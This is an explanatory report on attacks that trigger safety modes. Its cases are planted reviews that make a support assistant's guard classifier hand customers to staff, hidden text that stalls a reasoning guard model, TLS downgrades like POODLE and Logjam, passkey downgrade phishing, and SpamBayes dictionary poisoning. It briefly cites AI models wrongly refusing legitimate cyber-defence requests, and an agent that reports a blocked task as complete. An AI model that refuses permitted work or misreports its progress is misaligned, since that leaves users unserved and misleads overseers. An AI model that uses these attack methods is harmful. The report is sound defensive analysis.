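# Attacks that trigger AI safety modes to deny service or force a weaker fallback

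## What a safety mode is and how it becomes a target

A safety mode is a restricted or reduced state that a system enters when it detects danger or a fault. For example, a bank's website locks an account after several wrong passwords, a factory robot stops when someone walks into its cell, and a chatbot declines to answer a message that resembles a request for help with a crime. Engineers build these states to limit damage while someone finds out what is wrong. But a system can only react to signs of danger, so anyone who can produce those signs can trigger the safety mode on purpose.

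Attackers can exploit a safety mode in two main ways. In a forced restriction, the attacker triggers the safety mode to shut out legitimate users or stop legitimate work. In a forced downgrade, the attacker pushes the system onto a weaker protocol, model or check than it would normally use. Neither attack requires AI. For years, attackers could push browsers and servers onto outdated versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In a more recent variant, malware authors plant text in their code to make an AI model refuse to inspect it.

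Official security guidance treats safe modes as ordinary good practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one in its catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning*, a page from the US government's cloud-security programme, reproduces. Under this control, a system that detects certain conditions enters "a safe mode of operation" with certain restrictions. Each organisation defines the conditions and restrictions, but the control does not specify who causes the conditions. The catalogue, NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, also lists orderly degradation, shutdown, fallback to a manual mode and modes reserved for when a system is under attack. It advises organisations to consider whether keeping a service running during an incident conflicts with the ability to disable it automatically.

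### The five parts of a safety mode

Dividing a safety mode into five parts shows more clearly where an attacker can interfere than describing it as a condition and a restriction. The parts are the evidence the system reads, the trigger rule, the transition into the reduced state, the reduced state itself, and the recovery from it.

In a hypothetical example, an online furniture shop runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A second program screens every conversation for threats of violence. When it flags a message, the assistant stops answering and hands the conversation to the shop's staff.

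The evidence is everything the screening program reads. This includes the customer's message and may also include whatever the assistant fetched to answer it, such as the order record, the product page and other customers' reviews on that page. These texts have different authors, and each author can supply evidence of danger. A review of a popular bookcase enters every conversation in which the assistant looks up that bookcase.

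The trigger rule then decides when the evidence amounts to a trigger, which is the input or event that makes the system enter its safety mode. Suppose the program scores each text from 0 to 1 and the shop has set the limit at 0.8. A lower limit would catch more real threats, but also more jokes, such as a customer saying they will murder whoever packed the wardrobe. An attacker does not know the limit at first, but can work it out by seeing which messages cause a handover. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early analysis of attacks on learning systems, pointed out that feedback such as "Request denied" lets an adversary map what the system accepts by probing it.

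The transition is the switch into the safety mode, and its most important property is its scope. The shop might stop one reply, one conversation, one customer's account or the whole assistant, and the same flagged message does very different damage in each case. The shop also has to decide what happens to a half-finished refund and whether anyone is told about the switch. The shop's customer sees a notice, but automated systems often have no one watching. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI refusals in cyber defence, warns that a blocked agent may report the task complete while leaving a system exposed.

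In the reduced state, employees do the assistant's work, and they can handle only so many conversations. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 conversations an hour, the program normally flags 3 per cent of them, and ten employees can each clear twelve an hour. The staff then receive 60 flagged conversations an hour and can handle 120. If an attacker raises the flagged share to 10 per cent, which doesn't require breaking into anything, the staff receive 200 and the queue grows by 80 every hour.

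The reduced state can also be easier to attack than the normal one. The staff may be able to grant refunds that the assistant can't, and they may check less carefully when the queue is long. Spacecraft are a real example. According to SPARTA's *Subvert Protections via Safe-Mode* (2022), an entry in the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on space systems, vehicles in safe mode often relax their checks on the rate, size and time stamps of commands, while sending less telemetry to the ground. An attacker can wait for that state or induce it, then send commands that look like maintenance.

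Recovery returns the system to normal. In the shop, an employee reads the conversation and releases it. If the flag instead stays on the customer's account, the result is a persistent restriction, a safety mode that outlasts the request that triggered it. NIST's catalogue specifies recovery "to a known state", which is hard when the trigger is in stored data. If a planted review caused the handover and nobody removes the review, the next question about the bookcase will cause another handover.

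### How other people's text reaches the check

The shop's screening program is a safety classifier, an automated check, separate from the main model, that judges whether an input or output is allowed. A classifier that is a language model is called a guard model. Developers also train many main models to refuse certain requests without any outside check. AI agents are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. For these, *From Shield to Target* (2026) distinguishes training, which shapes the model's general behaviour, from a guardrail, an explicit decision layer that inspects each proposed action before it runs. Either can produce a refusal, and a user may not be able to tell which one did.

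The bookcase review is third-party content, meaning text that a model reads but its user did not write. Third-party content includes web pages, files, search results and the outputs of software tools. It is a security problem because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, compares this to the old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database executes part of what a visitor typed into a form. In the equivalent attack on a language model, called prompt injection, someone places text in the model's input that overrides the instructions its developer or user gave. When the text arrives through third-party content, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection.

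An injected instruction can restrict a system directly. In one technique from the taxonomy, the attacker tells a chatbot that it may not use its search function, which disables search for the user. But an attacker can also force a restriction without the model obeying anything, because the planted text only has to look dangerous to a classifier. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore does not, by itself, stop a separate classifier from flagging the page. Filters that look for prompt injection are safety classifiers too, and harmless text that resembles an injection can trigger them.

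### Failing closed and failing open

Sometimes the shop's classifier returns no verdict because it has crashed, timed out or produced an unreadable reply. A system fails closed if it then blocks the request, and fails open if it lets the request through. The shop's system will do one or the other, even if nobody there has decided which.

If the shop fails closed, every conversation goes to the staff while the classifier is down. An attacker who can overload the classifier can therefore force this restriction without writing any message that looks like a threat. If the shop fails open, customers notice nothing, but nobody screens for threats during the overload, and the attacker can take advantage of that.

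Attackers can deliberately cause a missing verdict. *From Shield to Target* describes an attack in which hidden text in fetched content imitates the format a reasoning guard model uses for its own analysis, which keeps the model reasoning endlessly. The attack increased the computation per call 13- to 63-fold, and 148-fold at worst, which also left other agents on the same machine short of computing resources. The operator's rule for a missing verdict then determines what the attacker gains.

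MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly, as falling back to a state less secure than other available options. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the machine that should receive it. If an attacker floods the switch's address table, the switch may revert to broadcasting everything, which lets an eavesdropper listen. According to the catalogue, designers choose this behaviour because they want to "fail functional" and keep support costs down. In this report's terms, broadcasting is the switch's fallback, the alternative path a system takes when its preferred one fails, and the flood is a forced downgrade.

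The opposite choice, blocking actions when a check fails, looks attractive for robots. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate between a language model and a robot's motors that rejects ordinary mission actions whenever a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the policy checker throws an error. The drawback, which the paper accepts, is that the robot may stop working when the gate, clock or network is unavailable. The design pre-authorises a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for help. The paper also warns against letting a controller carry out the model's raw command when the gate crashes.

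That warning concerns ordinary code around the model, and such code is often incomplete. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. In 82 per cent of them the program ran checks both before and after the call, yet only 5.3 per cent met every requirement that the researchers had derived for that call without looking at its code. The study covers far more than safety gates, but it gives little reason to assume that a gate handles an empty reply sensibly just because it exists.

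### The error that testing tends to leave out

A false negative is a dangerous input that a check lets through. A false positive is a harmless input that a check treats as dangerous. Attackers force restrictions by causing false positives, or by planting content that the check flags correctly but that the legitimate user had no part in.

Even without an attacker, false positives can outnumber correct alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, caught 85 per cent of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of harmless inputs. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages were violations, the model would flag 85 of them along with 891 harmless messages, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. On a set of prompt injections against agents, it caught only 54 per cent and blocked 10 per cent of harmless inputs.

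Security research has nevertheless concentrated on false negatives. This is understandable, since a missed attack can be a disaster, while a wrongly blocked customer is usually a nuisance. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) argued that the field had studied jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) but overlooked attackers who provoke false positives. The benchmarks that Vassilev and colleagues list for attacks on language models mostly test jailbreaks and prompt injection.

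Many evaluations of defences do not report how often the defence blocks harmless input in use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against documents planted in the collections that language models search. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence uses. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) found a usable false-positive rate for only three of six defences built for that protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

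Their audit of their own filter shows that a reported false-positive rate depends on what counts as a false positive. The filter can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-positive rate was 1.51 per cent if only blocks counted and 11.70 per cent if referrals counted too. It referred 68.5 per cent of all the test traffic to a person, though that share would be lower on a normal day because most of the test traffic was hostile. The furniture shop's handover is such a referral, so a vendor could leave it out of the false-positive rate it reports.

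Published false-positive rates also usually describe accidental errors. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that three 2024 models refused 12.2 per cent of 2,390 requests from students defending networks in a sanctioned competition. Nobody was trying to make the models refuse. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) attacks guardrails for robots to see how many unsafe instructions get through, then measures false positives on a set of safe instructions. This is a sensible test of everyday usability, but it doesn't measure how high an attacker could push the false-positive rate, which is the number that matters for a forced restriction.

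### Where these attacks fit among attacks on learning systems

The standard vocabulary comes from Barreno and colleagues, whose running example was an intrusion detector that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. They classified attacks by how the attacker influences the system, which security property the attack violates, and how specific its target is. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack works on the finished system, for instance by probing it. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors, whether missed intrusions or false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable. Any of these attacks may target one person or service, or hit indiscriminately.

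Applied to the furniture shop, the distinctions look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training | Teach the classifier that a certain kind of threat is harmless | Teach the classifier that ordinary complaints are threats |
| Choosing inputs | Word a real threat so that it scores below 0.8 | Plant a review that scores above 0.8 |

Most forced restrictions on language models belong in the lower right-hand cell, which received little attention in 2006. Barreno and colleagues described attacks in that cell as finding points that the learner misclassifies, and their discussion of exploratory attacks dealt with intrusions that evade detection.

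The 2025 NIST taxonomy keeps availability and integrity, and the division between attacks during training and attacks on a deployed system. It adds privacy and, for generative models, a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

Forced downgrades don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they often begin as one kind of attack and end as another. The attacker makes the strong check unavailable to get something past the weak one. Barreno and colleagues had already noticed a slower version that relies on human decisions, in which an attacker might cause so many errors that administrators switch the detector off. The false alarms are an attack on availability, but they benefit the attacker by leaving no detector in place to catch later intrusions.

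### Who bears the harm

The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in a forced restriction. The furniture shop's customer, for example, asked about a bookcase and was put in a queue. Zhang and colleagues model three parties: a server that runs the safeguard, a user who sends honest requests, and an attacker who interferes so that the server rejects those requests. Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and in many cases harms the model's primary user.

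The operator also loses staff time and business, and comes under pressure to loosen the limit or switch the classifier off. The harm can also reach someone who never used the system but relied on its check. For example, one of the flagged conversations might contain a real threat against a delivery driver. The classifier would catch it and the assistant would hand it over as designed, but it would sit behind several hundred complaints about bookcases, and the driver would leave the depot before anyone read it.

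## Forcing an older, weaker protocol: the case of TLS

TLS gives two computers a private channel across a network that neither of them controls. When a customer logs in to the furniture shop's website from a café, TLS lets the browser check that it has reached the real shop, hides the password from everyone else on the café's wireless network, and detects any attempt to alter the traffic. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), is meant to provide these protections even against an attacker who controls the whole network.

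Someone who runs the café's router comes close to that. They can't read the customer's TLS traffic, but they can delay, change or drop it. For years, that let them choose which version of the protocol the browser used. The protocol began as SSL, with versions 2.0 and 3.0, followed by TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Rescorla (2018) then specified TLS 1.3 in the first edition of the same standard.

### How a browser and a server agree on a version

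Browsers and servers of very different ages have to work together, so every connection begins with a negotiation called the handshake. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. The browser sends a greeting that contains a random number, the versions it supports, and a list of cipher suites, which are sets of encryption algorithms that work together.
2. The server picks a version and a cipher suite from what the browser offered, and replies with its choices and a random number of its own.
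3. The two sides exchange values from which each can compute the same secret key. The server proves its identity with a certificate and a digital signature.
4. Each side sends a Finished message, a checksum of the handshake that only someone with the secret key can compute.

If the browser offers TLS 1.2 and the shop's server only supports TLS 1.0, the server selects TLS 1.0 and the handshake continues. The Finished messages protect this ordinary negotiation from tampering. If an attacker removes TLS 1.2 from the browser's opening message to a server that does support it, the browser's record of the handshake differs from the server's. The checksums in the Finished messages then don't match, and the connection ends before the customer has typed anything.

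### A fallback that anyone on the network could trigger

Some servers broke the standard by dropping the connection when a browser offered a protocol version they did not recognise, instead of answering with an older one. To users, the website would have looked broken, but only in the newer browser. Browser makers therefore made the browser reconnect after a failed handshake and offer an older version as its highest, going lower still if that failed too. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) called this the "downgrade dance".

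With the workaround, the browser treated every failed handshake as a sign of an old server. But a weak wireless signal can also make handshakes fail, and an attacker on the network can make them fail at will. The attacker running the café's router only had to break the attempts that offered TLS 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The browser then offered SSL 3.0, the attacker let that attempt through, and the customer's connection used a protocol from the 1990s even though the browser and the shop both supported TLS 1.2.

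The attacker interfered with the evidence, one of the five parts of a safety mode. The browser treated a broken connection as proof of incompatibility, and anyone between the browser and the server could break the connection without a key or password.

The Finished messages did not detect this downgrade because each retry is a new handshake. In the last one, the browser offers SSL 3.0 as its highest version. The server accepts, both sides record the same messages, and the checksums match. The attacker interfered only with the earlier attempts, which those checksums do not cover.

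### POODLE

A forced downgrade is only useful to an attacker if the weaker version has a flaw they can exploit. In October 2014, Google's *This POODLE bites* disclosed such a flaw in SSL 3.0. The protocol was nearly 18 years old, but nearly all browsers still supported it, mostly as a fallback. The POODLE attack (Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption) required both forcing a connection to use SSL 3.0 and breaking that version's encryption.

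Once the connection used SSL 3.0, the attacker could gradually recover secrets such as a login cookie, which the browser sends with each request to show that the user has already signed in. With the cookie, the attacker could use the user's account without learning the password.

SSL 3.0 offered two kinds of encryption. One was already known to leak a secret that a browser sent over many connections, and the other had the POODLE flaw, for which Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable workaround. They concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left. Turning it off in either the browser or the server would stop the attack completely.

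Their advisory also recommended fixing the fallback, because some operators still occasionally needed SSL 3.0 for old equipment and because attackers could use the fallback to force downgrades between TLS versions, although these were much less serious.

### Telling the server that this is a retry

The fix became an internet standard, RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, which Moeller and Langley (2015) wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force. (Moeller is spelled Möller in the POODLE advisory.) The standard requires a small change to both the client and the server.

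When a browser retries a failed connection with an older version of TLS, it adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. The value doesn't correspond to any real cipher suite, so a server can never select it. It only signals that the browser supports a newer version and is using an older one because an earlier attempt failed. If a server that recognizes the signal supports a newer version than the one in the greeting, the fallback was unnecessary, and the server must refuse the connection with a fatal alert.

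In the café, the browser's second attempt now offers TLS 1.1 and includes the signal. The shop's server supports TLS 1.2, so it refuses the connection. A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.1 accepts the connection as usual.

The signal works because it marks the browser's greeting as a retry. Without it, nothing in the checksummed messages distinguishes a retry from an old browser's greeting, so the server can't tell them apart. An attacker who strips the signal out changes the handshake transcript, and the Finished messages expose the change. This depends on the Finished messages being trustworthy in the version the browser has fallen back to.

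Moeller and Langley also had to handle false positives. A network glitch can cause an unnecessary retry at a lower version without any attacker, and the server will refuse that retry too. The browser then simply tries again with its highest version. Some browsers also remember which version a server seemed to support. A browser that receives the alert must erase that memory, since otherwise an attack lasting a few seconds in a café could leave the user on a weaker version at home.

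The standard also describes how the signal can make legitimate connections fail. A large website may run on many machines, some updated and others so old that they drop the connection when offered a new version. A browser that falls back after reaching an old machine may reach an updated one on the retry, which will refuse the connection. Moeller and Langley advise operators to install the new software on every machine before enabling the new version. They also let browser makers leave the signal out while a new protocol version is being introduced, because a smooth fallback may be better than "potentially not being able to connect at all". However, they strongly recommend sending it when a browser falls back to SSL 3.0.

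The signal protects a connection only if both sides have installed it. Möller and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still force SSL 3.0 if both ends allowed it and either one lacked the update. In RFC 8996, the internet's standards body later deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the versions that made the signal necessary, and made Moeller and Langley's standard for it obsolete.

### FREAK and Logjam: weakening the cipher

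An attacker can also weaken the encryption without changing the protocol version. In the 1990s, United States export rules limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad, so the designers of SSL and TLS included deliberately weak "export-grade" cipher suites. These suites remained in the software after the rules ended. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reports that about a quarter of web servers still supported them some fifteen years after they were deprecated in 2000.

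Two attacks from 2015 exploited this, and they show how a downgrade can get past a check meant to catch it. Neither used the browser's fallback, and neither involved a safety mode, since nothing in the system was reacting to danger.

The first attack, FREAK, affected RSA, a common method for agreeing on a secret key. An attacker between the browser and the server could force connections from strong RSA down to the weaker export-grade RSA (Cryptography Engineering, *Attack of the week*, 2015). Vulnerable programs included Apple's Safari and Android software built on the OpenSSL library, and vulnerable websites included government ones.

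Bhargavan and colleagues trace FREAK to a programming error. The affected clients never offered export-grade cipher suites, but they still accepted export-grade keys. The fix was simple because the browser only had to reject a key it had not requested.

Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of key agreement, but it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. The attacker tricked the server into choosing an export-grade cipher suite, which made it use weak parameters. The browser had not offered that suite and still treated the connection as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. Many browsers at the time accepted whatever parameters the server sent.

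Two checks should have caught this. The first was the server's signature, but it covered the random numbers and the parameters, not the name of the cipher suite, so the browser couldn't use it to tell that the server had picked an export-grade suite. The second was the Finished messages, which did cover the cipher suite. But the browser and server computed those messages with the secret key they had just agreed on, and the attacker had made that key weak enough to break. After breaking it, the attacker could forge the Finished messages and hide the discrepancy.

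Logjam also limits what the fallback signal can do, because an attacker who can forge Finished messages can remove it from a greeting without either side noticing.

### A definition of downgrade resilience

By 2016, researchers had been documenting downgrade attacks on SSL and TLS for about twenty years, but most security proofs covered only one version and one cipher suite at a time. A proof that TLS 1.2 is secure with strong ciphers does not help a client that an attacker has forced onto weak ones. Bhargavan and colleagues set out to define what it means for the negotiation itself to be secure.

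Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had interfered. Each side starts with a configuration, meaning its list of supported versions and algorithms in order of preference. Given the two configurations, a function called Nego returns the mode, the combination of version, algorithms and identities, that the two sides would settle on by themselves. Take a browser's session π and the server session π′ that it is connected to. The browser's session counts as downgraded if it completes and

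π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg)

where cfg is each side's configuration. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of bringing this about.

The definition applies only to pairs of configurations for which the designers expect protection, and they must specify those pairs. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if both sides enable an entirely insecure mode, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from pushing them into it. The claim that a protocol is "downgrade secure" can therefore be strong or nearly empty, depending on how many pairs it covers.

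Bhargavan and colleagues found that TLS 1.2 protects a browser from downgrade attacks only if the configurations rule out weak algorithms, in which case there is nothing weak to fall back to. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, gives much stronger protection. When both sides authenticate with public keys and use strong signatures, each signs all the messages that determine the mode. A weak option on one side then does no harm as long as the two would not have chosen it without an attacker's interference. Bhargavan and colleagues also found new downgrade vulnerabilities in the standards for IKEv2, which sets up virtual private networks, and ZRTP, which encrypts internet phone calls.

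The difference between SSH and TLS 1.2 is what the signature covers. The paper illustrates this with a small made-up protocol. One side proposes a list of options, strong and weak, and the other picks one and signs its choice. An attacker deletes the strong options from the list in transit. The second side then picks the best remaining option and signs it, and the signature is valid. The first side can see that its partner chose a weak option, but not that its partner never received the strong ones. If the second side also signs the proposal it received, the first side can detect the deletion.

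Adding this kind of protection to a protocol already in use can create a new weakness. To stop attackers from forcing an older version, designers of earlier TLS versions had the browser repeat its highest version number inside an encrypted part of the handshake. Bhargavan and colleagues recount that many servers revealed whether the encrypted number matched the one in the greeting. Attackers could then decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching the responses, much as they can probe a learned filter.

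### What TLS 1.3 authenticates

In TLS 1.3, as in SSH, the server signs the handshake transcript, which includes the browser's full offer and the server's choice. It signs with its long-term key, which an attacker can't weaken by tampering with the negotiation, so TLS 1.3 removes the circular check that Logjam exploited. The Finished messages remain as a second check.

The signature alone was not enough, however. When Bhargavan and colleagues analysed the tenth draft of TLS 1.3, they found three ways round it:

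- An attacker could move the connection to TLS 1.2, where the new signature doesn't exist, and use any of the old attacks there.
- An attacker could break TLS 1.3 connections until the browser fell back. The fallback signal would not reliably prevent this, because weaknesses in TLS 1.2 could let the attacker forge the Finished messages that protect the signal.
- A server may ask the browser to send a second greeting with different key-agreement values. In the draft, the transcript started afresh at that point, which left the first exchange open to tampering.

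The working group made two fixes in the next draft. The first continued the transcript through the second hello message, so that the signature covers both hello messages. The second dealt with older versions of TLS and had to work without changing the format of TLS 1.2, which millions of servers already used.

The solution was to hide a message in the server's random number. TLS 1.2 signatures don't cover the version or the cipher suite, but they do cover the random numbers when the server creates a fresh key for each connection. The published standard therefore requires a server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to TLS 1.2 to replace the last eight bytes of its random number with a fixed marker. An old browser treats the marker as random data. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must check for the marker and end the connection if it finds it, because two sides that both support TLS 1.3 should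 not end up on TLS 1.2. An attacker who overwrites the marker invalidates the server's signature.

With the fallback signal, the browser indicates that it supports a newer version of TLS, and the server refuses the connection. The marker reverses these roles. Its advantage is that a signature protects it, whereas only the Finished messages protected the signal.

Accidental matches aren't a problem either, because an old server would produce one of the standard's two markers by chance only about once in nine quintillion connections. Few triggers for a safety mode have a false-positive rate anywhere near that low.

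Rescorla nevertheless calls the protection limited. It fails with an older form of RSA key agreement in which the server signs nothing during the handshake. TLS 1.3 dropped that form, but TLS 1.2 still allows it. The check is also newer than TLS 1.2, so many TLS 1.2 programs don't perform it.

Other changes reduce the need to fall back. A TLS 1.3 browser sets the version field that old servers mishandled to TLS 1.2 and lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, which a correctly written server ignores if it doesn't recognise it. TLS 1.3 handshakes can also be made to look like TLS 1.2 handshakes, because some of the equipment between browsers and servers mishandled anything that looked new. The standard now advises against reconnecting with older versions because doing so is open to downgrade attacks, and it bans SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1.

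Where a retry is still necessary, the standard limits what the browser should change. A TLS 1.3 browser can send some data early, before the handshake has finished, but this fails if the server runs an older version. The browser may then retry without the early data, but it should not disable TLS 1.3. In the downgrade dance, by contrast, any failure led the browser to retry with an older version.

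The move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by quantum computers, raises the same issue. Browsers and servers need to support both old and new methods of key agreement during the changeover, and the 2026 edition of the standard already uses broader wording to cover the new ones. An attacker who could remove the post-quantum option undetected today could record the traffic and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. The signature over the transcript should prevent this, because the attacker would have to forge it during the handshake, using today's machines. That protection would fail if quantum computers could forge the old signatures during the handshake and browsers still accepted them.

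### The attacker can still cut the connection

None of these repairs keeps the customer connected, because the person who runs the café's router can still discard every packet. TLS does not try to prevent that. Rescorla's list of what a handshake should guarantee includes secret keys, authentication and protection against downgrades, but not that the handshake will succeed. Bhargavan and colleagues likewise count a session as downgraded only if it completes, so a protocol that never connected anyone would meet their definition of security against downgrades.

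In 2014, the shop's page loaded normally while the attacker tried to recover the customer's cookie. With the repairs in place, the same interference produces an error message. The attacker can still keep the customer off the site, but can no longer get the cookie and use it to take over the account. The customer can see that something is wrong and switch to a mobile connection. The error doesn't prove that there was an attack, because a glitch can look the same.

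The repairs also give the attacker new triggers. Someone on the network could add the fallback signal to the greeting of a genuinely old browser, and an updated server would refuse the connection. But anyone who can alter a greeting can also discard it, so the attacker could already have blocked that connection. That is why failing closed is an easy choice in TLS. The furniture shop's assistant is in a worse position, because someone who writes a bookcase review normally can't cut other customers off, and the screening program gives them a way to do it.

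### When people do the falling back

Sign-in systems have a similar problem. A passkey is a cryptographic key, usually stored on a phone, computer or small security key, that signs a user in to one website. Passkeys, which follow a standard called FIDO, resist phishing because a key registered with the real site won't work on a copy at another address. But many services that accept passkeys also accept a weaker method, such as a code from an app, in case the passkey is unavailable.

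*Don’t Phish-let Me Down*, published by the security company Proofpoint in August 2025, showed that a phishing site sitting between the user and the real service can make the user sign in with one of those weaker methods instead of a passkey. The attacker then intercepts the code and, as Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity firm flags FIDO authentication downgrade phishing attack risk* reported, the session cookie, which was also the target in POODLE. Proofpoint built the attack itself and had not seen criminals use it, but still called such downgrades a significant emerging threat. It continued to recommend passkeys.

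Criminals have tried a simpler approach, persuading users to give up the stronger protection themselves. *Threat actors*, from the sign-in software company Okta, describes attackers who asked privileged users to remove their security keys, in the hope that the system would then allow a weaker sign-in method. In more recent attempts, fake sign-in pages made users think that their key was defective. These users took an error message written by the attacker as evidence of a broken key, much as the browser took a broken connection as evidence of an old server.

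According to Okta, these downgrades work only if the user has a weaker method enrolled, and an administrator can block them by requiring a phishing-resistant method for the service. Like switching off SSL 3.0, this also locks out legitimate users who can't use the stronger option. An employee whose only security key is defective can't sign in until someone replaces it.

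## Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks legitimate mail

An attacker may need only the victim's email address to interfere with a spam filter, whereas interfering with a TLS handshake requires a position between the browser and the server. Many filters retrain on the mail that arrives, so one person's messages can change how the filter treats everyone else's. Researchers call this poisoning. It changes the filter's rule itself, unlike the TLS attack, which supplied false evidence to a fixed rule.

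Moving a message to the spam folder is a small safety mode, and an attacker who makes the filter move legitimate mail there has forced a restriction. The customer in the café saw an error message, but a recipient who never opens the spam folder doesn't find out that the message was moved, and the sender usually assumes it arrived.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is a free spam filter from the early 2000s. It splits each message into words, including pieces of the headers and of any web addresses, and learns from examples that someone has already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, set out most of the mathematics in 2003. For each word w, the filter first computes

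p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

where b(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word that appears only in spam gets 1, and a word that appears only in legitimate mail gets 0. Because the formula uses shares, it doesn't matter whether the inbox as a whole is 10 per cent spam or 90 per cent.

A word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else would also get 1, on very thin evidence. Robinson therefore mixed in a prior guess:

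f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score to assume for an unknown word, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A new word then scores 0.5, and its score depends more and more on the counts as examples accumulate.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling several pieces of statistical evidence:

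H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of words used. H falls towards 0 when many words are typical of legitimate mail, and S falls towards 0 when many are typical of spam. The message score I is therefore close to 0 for legitimate mail and close to 1 for spam. When a friend forwards a spam message to discuss it, the email contains many words typical of each kind, so H and S are both near 0 and the score is near 0.5.

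By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less and as spam if it scores above 0.9. It labels everything in between "unsure". Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, users generally agreed that the unsure messages were hard to classify. A typical example was the first marketing email from a company the user did business with.

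### What a hundred messages do to a word

Suppose the furniture shop trains SpamBayes on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "bookcase" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones, so p = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.008) = 0.048, and smoothing raises this to 0.058. An attacker then sends the shop 100 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter retrains. The word now appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, so p = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008) = 0.714, and the smoothed score is 0.713.

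The same 100 messages affect other words very differently:

| Word in the attack messages | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thanks" | 2,000 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| "bookcase" | 40 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| a new customer's surname | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The spam score for "thanks" hardly changes because so much legitimate mail contains the word. The surname, which the filter used to ignore, becomes almost conclusive evidence of spam. The 100 messages really are spam, so a person who checked the labels would find nothing to correct.

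### The dictionary attack

For several years, people who built and sold spam filters disagreed about whether poisoning worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published tests and concluded that it was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Most of the attacks in the review tried to get spam delivered. Graham-Cumming's own attempt at this needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages past the filter. A 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd caused filters to block legitimate mail by adding common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

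In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could do much more damage with far fewer messages. They chose SpamBayes because it relied on learning alone and had more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends mail to an organisation that regularly retrains its filter, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the filter always learns the attack messages as spam.

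The dictionary attack requires no knowledge of the victim except their language. Each attack message contains a huge vocabulary, so training the filter on it raises the spam score of almost every word a legitimate sender might use. Paul Graham, whose essay on spam inspired SpamBayes, had argued that spammers couldn't exploit the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail because they couldn't work out what those words were, but a dictionary attacker has much less need to know them.

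Nelson and colleagues built their test inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the email archive of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They then added 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the total, containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. This caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. An English dictionary with 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

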